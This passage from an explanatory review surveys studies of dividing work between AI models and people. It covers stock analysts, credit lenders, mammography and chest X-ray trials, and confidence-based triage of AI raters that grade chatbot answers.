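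These models predate current language models, which process text far better. The analysts' advantage on intangible assets may have shrunk since then, particularly where the relevant facts had already been published.

### Analysts with AI of their own

Analysts can also respond to software by changing how they study a company. Grennan and Michaely found that when posts about a stock increased, analysts asked more questions on the company's earnings calls, where managers discuss results. Fewer of the questions were about things that are easy to measure, and more were about things that are hard to measure. But the researchers identified hard-to-measure topics by just four words ("adapt", "brand", "engage" and "technology"), and the increase in questions about them was only weakly significant. It is also debatable whether these topics are hard to measure, since a social media company can count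 engagement as easily as a shop counts sales.

The evidence on meetings is stronger. When a stock became heavily discussed, analysts took part in about 2.7 more meetings with managers or investors per quarter, an increase of roughly 25%. An analyst's forecasts for a stock also became more accurate as the stock's exposure rose. So some analysts seem to have stayed with the heavily discussed stocks and looked for facts that the software lacked.

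Shanthikumar and Yoo, in *Beyond Automation*, found a similar change at banks that invest in AI for their own analysts. These analysts updated their forecasts sooner after companies filed annual reports, especially once the filings were in a format software could read easily. They took part in more earnings calls, and their forecasts were better and bolder, particularly where private information was important and obtainable. They also began to cover new companies and industries. Shanthikumar and Yoo conclude that software saves analysts time on public documents, and that analysts use this time to gather private information.

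Who has the AI may explain why coverage widened even though Grennan and Michaely found that exposed analysts leave. An analyst has to compete with software that every investor can use, but becomes more productive with software the bank has bought. Grennan and Michaely also found that analysts left less often when their employers had bought AI or data companies. However, a bank that can afford such purchases may be a better place to work for other reasons, and may be expanding its coverage anyway. Shanthikumar and Yoo's consistent results from Morgan Stanley's launch of an AI research assistant cover only one bank, but they partly answer this objection.

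In all the studies, analysts put more effort into information that software cannot easily get, but the studies do not establish that analysts move to unpredictable companies. A bank might even start covering a company because software has made it cheap to follow, which would be the opposite of the housing pattern.

*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) examines almost 47,000 analyst reports from before and after December 2023, when the data provider FactSet added an AI assistant to its service. Reports that cited FactSet then used 26 percent more sources and covered 24 percent more topics, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts. Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who covered complicated sets of companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. A machine-learning model given the same information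 showed no such decline, so the extra material was probably sound and the analysts were probably too busy to weigh it properly.

Xue and colleagues could see only whether a report cited FactSet, not whether its author used the assistant. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so the later group includes many new users. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any plan that gives people more information and harder cases at the same time.

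### Lenders who can overrule a score

Lending studies can measure whether people's judgment led to better outcomes, which the housing study and most of the analyst studies do not. In *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) ran a randomised experiment with suppliers that sell goods on credit. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service that scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. Costello serves on Credit2B's advisory board.

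According to Costello and colleagues' 2019 draft, a randomly chosen half of 428 lenders received an on-screen slider on November 30, 2018. The slider let them raise or lower the recommended limit, and they were told to use their private information. The other half kept the old screen. Lenders with the slider then departed further from the recommendations. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, but did not lend more in total. Their biggest changes therefore favoured customers they thought the model had underrated, much as Raymond's human investors moved toward houses that a model underpredicted.

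Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13 percent more among the lenders with the slider. The improvement came from private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn, where the score had little data and lenders improved on it. The slider made no detectable difference for publicly traded companies or for private ones with social media accounts, where the score had more data. This fills a gap in Grennan and Michaely's study, which also uses social media as a sign of how much a model can learn.

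The experiment compared more discretion with less, not people with a machine. Even before it began, actual lending differed from the recommended limit by 62 percent on average. Two months is also a short time to judge credit decisions. Costello and colleagues did not register in advance which customer groups they would compare, but they chose the groups based on earlier theories of lending, which makes a chance finding less likely.

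People compared much less favourably with algorithms in car lending. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), another randomised experiment, compared loans approved and priced by an algorithm with loans handled by human underwriters. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had 6.8 percent lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but their results got much worse on risky and complex loans, while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady. Giving the algorithm the easy loans and people the hard ones would therefore have worked less well than the reverse.

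The underwriters worked without the algorithm's advice, which might have helped them. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies loan officers who had such advice, at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 until mid-2023, an AI system decided every application. The company then brought back human officers, partly because a legal cap on interest rates had led the system to reject too many applicants. Each officer now reads the system's recommendation, interviews the applicant online for about half an hour, and makes the final decision.

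For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the officers' terms with the estimated profit on the system's terms. On average, the officers reduced profit by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent, and their median effect was close to zero. They did better when their written comments contained information such as the state of the applicant's supply chain or whether relatives would help with repayments. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the applicant, when the applicant had also borrowed elsewhere, and when they had no experience in the applicant's industry.

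The average is less reliable than these differences. The study includes only approved loans, so an officer gets no credit for turning down a bad loan that the system would have approved. For the 61 percent of loans in the sample that the system had recommended rejecting, the estimate also depends on what the company would have earned by lending the money to somebody else.

The lending results suggest that cases can be hard for different reasons, which call for different treatment. Costello and colleagues' small private companies were hard to score because little was known about them, and a supplier who dealt with them every week could supply some of the missing information. A complicated car loan or an applicant with several debts may come with plenty of recorded facts that are hard to weigh. An interview does not make the weighing easier, and people's errors may grow faster than the model's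 as cases get more complicated. The overloaded analysts in Xue and colleagues' study had the same difficulty weighing information. A manager cannot judge from a model's uncertainty alone whether a case needs another fact or more careful calculation.

### Choice, pay and informed borrowers

Raymond's human investors choose their own houses and keep the profit when they are right. Suppliers who extend credit are in a similar position, since they can leave the slider alone and they bear the loss if a customer doesn't pay. Analysts have some choice of stocks, but their pay depends only partly on accuracy. Brokerages also reward them for the trading their research brings in, and Grennan and Michaely cite an annual survey in which investors rank earnings estimates and stock picks as the least important things analysts provide.

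The Chinese lender gives some idea of how much pay matters. In July 2024 it began explicitly counting both the number of loans officers approved and the default rate on their past loans when evaluating them. Chen and colleagues found that the officers' private information then added more to profit and their personal connections did less damage, but complicated applications did more damage than before. Better incentives seem to have made the officers more careful about whom they favoured, but did not make difficult applications easier to assess.

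Analysts also differ from house buyers in that they don't need anyone's consent to cover a stock. If analysts moved away from data-rich stocks, as the evidence on new coverage suggests, people can make this kind of shift without adverse selection.

Borrowers can choose whether to accept credit, and a company that knows it is about to run out of cash has good reason to accept a limit that a model has set too high. None of these lending studies tests whether borrowers take advantage of a model's errors. The nearest evidence concerns people's errors. In Costello and colleagues' draft, lenders with the slider departed most from the recommendations for customers that several suppliers were competing to serve, and those customers' payment records got worse. Costello and colleagues think the lenders knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. Orders did rise by 68 percent more than in the comparison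 group, although an increase that large is hard to reconcile with unchanged total lending. The worse payment records could also reflect the winner's curse, in which the lenders who overruled the model won customers by overestimating them and bore the loss.

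## Hospital trials in which software decides what doctors read

Hospitals can test triage unusually well, because they can randomise patients and later learn from biopsies who had the disease. Much of the evidence comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), though fewer than 1 in 100 women screened have cancer. Many countries are short of radiologists, so it would help to know which scans need only one reader.

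### One reader or two

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish trial called MASAI, which randomly divided 105,934 women between standard double reading and reading supported by AI. A commercial system called Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2 percent of the group.

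The software also changed how the radiologists read the scans. They could see its score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, they first looked at the images without marks, then switched on marks around suspicious areas. For roughly the riskiest 1 percent, they were told to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The table also includes the trial's final results, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of all diagnosed cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found.

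| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers (95 percent confidence interval, 9 to 51 percent). False alarms hardly changed.

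Triage explains the reduced workload, but probably not the extra cancers found. Removing a second reader is unlikely to increase detection, so the improvement probably came mainly from the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall. Hernström and colleagues mention a Spanish study that is consistent with this. Two radiologists there read every scan with AI support and found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in a matched group screened before AI was introduced. A third group in MASAI, with two readers and AI marks on every scan, would have shown how many cancers the programme missed by dropping the second reader.

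At least one radiologist read every scan in the trial, and the radiologists often overruled the software. They recalled only 38.9 percent of the women in the riskiest group, despite the instruction. If they had recalled all 655, there could have been up to 400 more false alarms, an increase of about half. MASAI is therefore good evidence that a programme can move its radiologists' attention from low-scoring scans to high-scoring ones. It does not test what happens when nobody looks at the low-scoring scans.

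Most of the sixteen radiologists were also very experienced, and eleven read over 5,000 screening scans a year. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* lists this among the trial's limitations, since a less experienced reader working alone might miss more cancers.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

If single reading had missed more cancers, the AI group should have had more interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. It had 82, compared with 93 in the other group. The difference could easily be chance, because the data are consistent with anything from a 35 percent fall in the rate to an 18 percent rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a 20 percent rise, and it narrowly met that standard.

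AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than screening in the other group, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the AI group afterwards. By the end of the follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. The trial assigned women at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone undiagnosed for at least another two years without AI-supported screening.

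Finding a cancer early can save a life, but some tumours grow too slowly ever to cause trouble, and treating those does harm. The evidence on whether the extra cancers found in the AI group needed treatment is mixed. That group had 58 more invasive tumours of 20 millimetres or less, which are easier to treat, and no more of the least aggressive tumours confined to the milk ducts. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, with 100 in the AI group compared with 67 in the control group. The AI group's higher sensitivity doesn't help settle the question, because a harmless cancer found at screening counts as a success.

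The next round of screening should help show whether the software found dangerous cancers early. If it did, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group, and fewer advanced ones. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, has called for studies of later rounds.

### Other programmes, and scans that nobody reads

Two national programmes report similar gains from non-randomised comparisons. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, Denmark's detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 scans with AI, while false alarms fell and radiologists' workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the rate was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. The groups compared may have differed in other ways, such as the age of the equipment, but it is reassuring that the results agree with the trial.

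The amount of work saved depends mostly on the threshold each programme sets for triage, so *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, does not average the savings. Changes in the share of women recalled ranged from a 21 percent fall in an American practice to a 13 percent rise in Spain. The review attributes this variation to the threshold and to how programmes settle disagreements.

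The review lists a Danish simulation, published by Lauritzen and colleagues in 2022, in which readings fell by 62.6 percent. A programme that starts with two readers per scan can cut its readings by at most half if it keeps one reader for every scan, so some scans must have had no reader. The simulation applied a rule to 114,421 old scans. The software cleared the lowest-scoring scans and recalled the women with the very highest scores, both without a radiologist, and used the radiologists' original decisions for the rest. The rule would have caught 779 of the 1,118 cancers found at screening or in the interval afterwards, compared with the 791 that the radiologists caught.

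The rule would have avoided a quarter of the false alarms, and its net loss of 12 cancers looks small next to the time saved. Because 12 is a net figure, the software may have missed more than 12 cancers that radiologists caught, while catching others that they missed. Like the study of eye photographs, the simulation doesn't test how doctors would read the remaining scans without the easy ones mixed in.

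Developers often describe how safe it is to leave scans unread by citing the negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who are healthy. This figure is high for almost any screening system because few patients have cancer. About 8 women in every 1,000 in MASAI's AI group were found to have cancer by the end of follow-up, so a program that cleared everybody would have a negative predictive value of 99.2 percent. A better measure is how many of the cancers were among the cleared scans.

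### Radiologists who see the software's prediction

MASAI's radiologists seem to have benefited from AI advice, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found no average benefit in an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The software, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each of several conditions. It was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists.

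Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the software's prediction added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The history included laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. The software could not read this information, so it serves as the unrecorded features in this trial. Some radiologists read the same patient under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. Five chest specialists judged all 324 patients, and their average opinion served as the correct answer.

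Seeing the patient's history made the radiologists more accurate. Seeing the software's prediction did not, on average, even though they moved their answers toward it. Their accuracy rose when the prediction was confident and fell when it was uncertain. The prediction also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves and made confident ones less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two mistakes in combining information. To describe them, they use odds, meaning the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. If half of all patients have the condition, their model becomes

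log(final odds) = *a* × log(software's odds) + *b* × log(radiologist's own odds)

If the software's and the radiologist's opinions are independent and well calibrated, the correct weights are *a* = 1 on the software's and *b* = 1 on the radiologist's own. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) cites estimates from an earlier version of the experiment of 0.26 for *a* and 0.87 for *b*, so the radiologists gave the software far too little weight. Suppose the software puts the chance of pneumonia at 90 percent and the radiologist puts it at 30 percent. If the two opinions are independent, the right answer is 79 percent, but the estimated weights give 46 percent.

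Underweighting the prediction could not by itself make anyone less accurate, since even a little good information helps. The harm comes from the double counting described earlier, because the radiologist and the software both rely on the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that suggests a 70 percent chance of pneumonia, then reads that the patient has no cough and settles on 40 percent. The software, using only the shadow, gives 70 percent. This adds no new information, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 40 percent. Treating the prediction as fresh evidence would raise it to 61 percent at full weight, and to about 47 percent with the weights above.

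For the radiologists in the experiment, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most patients are better off if the software decides alone or a radiologist decides without seeing the prediction. Their calculation weighs errors against the cost of the radiologist's time and resembles the deferral rules described earlier. If radiologists combined the prediction with their own information perfectly, seeing it could never make their decisions worse. It would then be best to let the software decide the cases where it is confident and show radiologists its prediction on the others. If training taught radiologists to combine the information properly, many more patients would go to a radiologist with AI support.

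One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since argued for separate roles in an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). They would separate the roles less strictly than the calculation suggests, since one of their proposals still leaves some cases to radiologists and AI together, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

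The experiment's standard of truth, the judgment of five specialists, has a weakness. The specialists saw each patient's clinical history, so radiologists who didn't see it were less likely to agree with them, whether or not the history pointed to the right diagnosis. The specialists may also miss the same things as the other radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues found the same results when they constructed the standard in several other ways, but most chest conditions have no definitive test to check it against.

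MASAI did have biopsies, which may be one reason for the different result. Its radiologists also used the software for up to 20 months and learned the outcomes for the women they recalled, whereas participants in the experiment saw fifty examples beforehand. The MASAI radiologists also had instructions for handling the highest scores, so they had less room to weigh the evidence badly.

### Designing the division of cases

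Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested a way of dividing cases directly, with members of the public who checked facts. About 1,500 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true after seeing a probability from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in 2024. The researchers call the share that people got right *V*(*x*), where *x* is the probability they saw. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the software alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. So the software should decide whenever

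*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

At *x* = 0.5, people were right 62 percent of the time and the software 50 percent. People did worse than the software when *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, because they overruled it too often. The researchers then tested several arrangements on a second group of participants.

| Who decides | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the software's prediction | 68.9% |
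| People, with the prediction | 72.3% |
| Software alone | 73.3% |
| Software when confident, people without its prediction otherwise | 74.7% |
| Software when confident, people with its prediction otherwise | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements worked best, and showing people the prediction on their share made almost no difference. The radiology experiment also supported separating the roles, but there the reason was that radiologists trusted the software too little. The fact-checkers were overconfident in their own judgment, and 29 percent of the statements they called definitely false were true.

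The August 2026 version of the paper estimates that with a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, the share of statements that should go to people would fall from 45.5 to 13.9 percent. The gain over using the software alone would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

This estimate assumes, perhaps optimistically, that people would do as well on the statements the new model is unsure about as they did on those the old model was unsure about. GPT-4o was sometimes unsure about things that anyone could look up, but a statement that a stronger model is still unsure about after a web search is more likely to be obscure or badly worded. When the researchers examined 20 of the new model's apparent errors, they attributed 12 to a wrong or ambiguous label in the database. If people also do badly on these harder statements, their contribution could be smaller than 0.4 points.

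### When the reader meets more cancers, or fewer

Triage changes how often a reader sees the thing they are looking for, which can affect how often they miss it. In a 2005 study, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 image in 100 did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

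Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In a 2013 study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of an American screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same hundred mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. They knew the session was a test, which may have made them more careful, so rarity might not account for the whole difference.

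An earlier experiment by David Gur and colleagues (2003) seems to conflict with this result. It varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2 and 28 percent and found no significant change in how well readers told normal from abnormal. But its measure of accuracy doesn't reflect how readily a reader reports an abnormality. Both results could be right if readers who rarely see tumours can detect them just as well but need stronger evidence before reporting one. Readers who see tumours often would then miss fewer and raise more false alarms.

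Suppose 10,000 women are screened and 80 of them have cancer, about the same rate as in MASAI, and the software puts 70 of the cancers in the highest-scoring tenth of scans. A radiologist who reads every scan sees a cancer once in 125 scans. The rate is about one in 14 in the highest-scoring tenth and one in 900 in the rest. The prevalence effect should make the radiologist more alert to the 70 cancers and less alert to the other 10.

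This can be worthwhile even if nobody reads the low-scoring scans. A single radiologist who misses 30 percent of the 80 cancers misses 24. If the software clears the lower nine tenths of scans, it misses all 10 cancers there. The total is still 24 if the radiologist misses only 20 percent of the other 70, a rate between the two that Evans and colleagues measured. But the result depends heavily on how many cancers the software puts in the top tenth. If it put only 50 there, the programme would miss 30 before the radiologist read any scans.

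Hernström and colleagues used the effect deliberately, showing radiologists the risk scores partly to make them more hesitant to recall women with low scores and less hesitant to recall those with high scores. They call this a "beneficial bias". The trial's results are consistent with it, but the marks on the images could have produced the same improvement.

The bias works against the patient when the score is wrong. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 where the software missed the cancer. Radiologists found a median of 71 percent of those cancers without AI and 39 percent with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less closely with AI. The software made mistakes on nearly half of the mammograms, far more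 than in practice, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often this happens. But it shows that a reader may fail to correct the software's misses on the low-scoring scans where a single reader is the only safeguard.

How alert people stay when they review AI outputs depends on which outputs they get. A good triage rule sends them outputs that often contain mistakes, which should keep them alert. Someone who checks a sample of the accepted outputs sees few mistakes, which should make them less alert, and this problem gets worse as the model improves because mistakes become rarer.

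### Doctors who get used to the software

The prevalence effect can appear within a single session, but skill changes more slowly. The best-known evidence on changes in skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out growths. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They compared the examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

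The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. When doctors worked without AI, the rate fell from 28.4 percent before AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards, a drop of 6.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise, and he suggested that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

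Scimex quotes a comment published with the study that calls it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. But Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors could have influenced the result. Workload is an obvious candidate. The study includes 795 examinations from before the change and 1,382 from after it, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Randomisation doesn't rule this out, because the comparison is between the periods before and after the change, and randomisation only decided who got AI in the second.

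The timing also makes a true loss of skill less likely. Reiss notes that the data run from September 2021 to March 2022, which leaves only about three months of AI use. Experienced doctors probably don't forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, but they might well get used to waiting for the software to point one out, and look less actively when it is off. That habit would be just as bad for the patient but should be easier to reverse. The researchers could have tested this by following the doctors through several months without AI.

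Radiologists' behaviour can change over longer periods too. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the software reported. By the second year they rejected 12 percent. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully, especially as the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled. Agreement would rise in either case, so to tell which happened, someone would have to establish which of the rejected clots, and which of the newly accepted ones, were real.

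None of these studies measures the long-run effect of seeing only hard cases. The Polish doctors and the radiologists in the hospital system saw every kind of patient, and MASAI's radiologists read both low-scoring and high-scoring scans. If Bainbridge is right that unused skills decay, radiologists who see only hard cases would lose their sense of what a normal scan looks like. But a radiologist who sees one cancer in every 14 scans gets far more practice at recognising cancer than one who sees one in every 125. After a screening programme stops sending radiologists the easy scans, it could find out which effect is stronger by adding old scans with known outcomes to their daily work, as Evans and colleagues did, and repeating the test every year.

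## Experiments in which people check the AI answers a model is unsure of

Companies that build chatbots pay people to rate the answers. They use the ratings to train models to give answers people judge to be good, and to check whether a new version is better than the last. Expert ratings are slow and expensive (*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, 2026), so developers now give much of the work to AI raters, which are models that grade other models' answers. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) put the cost of 1,000 judgments at about $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 and about 4 cents for JEV, a specialised judge that gives a verdict without an explanation.

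AI raters make mistakes too, so one compromise is to accept their ratings when the raters are confident and send the rest to people. Breast screening uses the same kind of triage, but with a risk score instead of the model's confidence.

### Fact-checking a chatbot

One part of *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study at Google DeepMind, had people work only on items that the model was unsure of. None of the hospital studies did this.

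The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, might say that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Raters decided whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as the correct answer.

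The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, select useful quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33 on average, and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that produced that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 runs produced the verdict "accurate", that was the final verdict, with a confidence of 0.61.

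The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The researchers had not selected them for skill at fact-checking, but the raters could search the web, as the AI did. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. A single rater was right 75.1 percent of the time, the majority vote 80.6 percent (an appendix gives 84.7 percent), and the AI 87.7 percent.

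The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority otherwise. This sent 280 sentences, about 15 percent of the total, to people. Although people were less accurate than the AI on average, their majority was right on 71.3 percent of these sentences, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. The combination was right on 89.3 percent of all sentences.

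The rule was fairly good at finding mistakes. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and about 111 of them were among the 280 it referred. No person would have seen the other 125, so even perfect reviewers could have raised accuracy only to about 93.5 percent.

This gain took roughly 1,500 ratings, or about 60 hours at people's usual speed, and they corrected about 30 more sentences than they spoiled. In a later round, a single unaided rater was right on 67.3 percent of the referred sentences. Using one such rater instead of a vote would have cut the gain from 1.6 points to about 1.

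Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones. But accuracy was also higher than the AI's alone across a range of thresholds below 0.74, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

### Which kinds of help worked on the hard sentences

In the second round, the researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72. Everyone rated only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or less. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. The table gives the percentage of correct ratings on the 280 referred sentences for five of the groups.

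| What raters saw | All referred sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9 | no clear change | no clear change |

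The 45 percent figure follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people about 15 points more accurate when the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40 percent of the referred sentences, so the benefit and the harm nearly cancelled out.

The AI was wrong on only about 8 percent of the sentences it settled itself. If its verdict influenced people as much on those sentences, it would help far more often than it hurt. A company that tests an assistant on a typical mix of items could therefore choose one that works badly for its reviewers, who see only the uncertain items.

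Another group saw the AI's confidence score, labelled low, medium or high, along with its reasoning and verdict, and still became less accurate when the AI was wrong. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) cites many studies in which people struggled to use a prediction's stated confidence to judge when to trust it. After triage the score may be even less useful, because it is low on every item the reviewer sees.

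The quotations seem to have worked because they saved people some searching without telling them what to conclude. The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence that the reasoning and verdicts did harm, which had a p-value below 0.001. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and only the quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, with a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still look this good about a fifth of the time.

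Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people shown the quotations, and the majority vote was then right on 84.5 percent of the referred sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave the study's best accuracy, 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent when the raters were the unaided beginners of the first round. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

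A third round suggests that much of it did. Unaided raters were right on 74.1 percent of the referred sentences, up from 67.3 percent in the second round. Combining their majority vote with the AI gave 90.3 percent accuracy, and adding the quotations gave 90.5 percent, no detectable improvement. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its confidence, cut their individual accuracy on the referred sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent.

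This is some evidence that people who review mostly hard cases don't quickly lose their skill, as Bainbridge's work on automation might lead one to fear. But the raters had seen easier sentences in the first round, and some had worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. The better raters may also have been more likely to come back.

Expert reviewers can miss an AI judge's mistakes too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and the researchers had planted errors in about a quarter of the assessments. The experts objected to 44 percent of the planted errors and to 10 percent of the correct assessments. If the same rates held where only 5 assessments in 100 were wrong, the experts would catch about two errors and object to nine or ten correct assessments. Triage would improve that ratio by sending them assessments with a higher share of errors,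 though they would still miss more than half of those errors.

Gemini 1.5 Pro is far behind current models, so the accuracy figures are out of date. A better rater would refer fewer sentences to people, who might find them harder, as with the stronger model in the Wikipedia experiment.

### When a model is wrong about its own confidence

A confidence rule depends on the rater being calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If it rates 100 answers with 80 percent confidence, about 80 of those ratings should be correct. If only 65 are, the rater is overconfident, and a company that accepts all 100 without human review gets 35 errors instead of the 20 it expected.

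Jain and colleagues' rater was fairly well calibrated, but many raters are not. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) asked AI judges which of two answers people would prefer. On one set of comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people 72 percent of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 22 points on average. They reduced the gap to about 10 points by giving the model sample judgments from five people, asking it to imitate each person, and basing its confidence on how much the five imitations agreed.

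Because even this improved confidence may be wrong, Jung and colleagues test possible thresholds on a few hundred comparisons that people have already judged. Suppose the target is 90 percent agreement with people. A strict threshold accepts 200 of the judge's verdicts, and people disagree with 12 of them, or 6 percent. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 9 percent, which is still under the 10 percent limit, so the threshold passes. A looser threshold accepts 300 verdicts, and people disagree with 27 of them, or 9 percent. The true rate could plausibly be more than 11 percent, so this threshold fails. The method starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it until the next step would fail.

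This guarantees that, for at least 90 percent of the samples that might be used to set the threshold, the accepted verdicts will agree with people at least as often as the target requires. The table shows the results of 1,000 random divisions of the data, compared with simply trusting GPT-4's confidence.

| Task and target | Method | Share the AI settled | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
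| Summaries, 90% agreement | Trust the stated confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Summaries, 90% agreement | Test the threshold first | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | Trust the stated confidence | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | Test the threshold first | 63.2% | 91.0% |

When its confidence scores were trusted without testing, the AI appeared able to settle nearly all the chatbot comparisons, but it almost always missed the target. When the threshold was tested first, the AI left between 37 and 44 percent of the comparisons unsettled. An organisation that planned its review team using the untested scores would need about eight times as many reviewers for the chatbot answers as it had planned.

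The guarantee is an average over the accepted items, so a judge could meet the target while doing badly on a small group, such as questions about medicine. It also assumes that later items resemble the test sample. Jung and colleagues relaxed this assumption by setting the threshold on answers from some chatbots and using it on answers from others, and the judge still met the target more than 90 percent of the time. This suggests that the guarantee can extend to new chatbots, but other changes could still break it, such as Doku's example of tastes changing over time.

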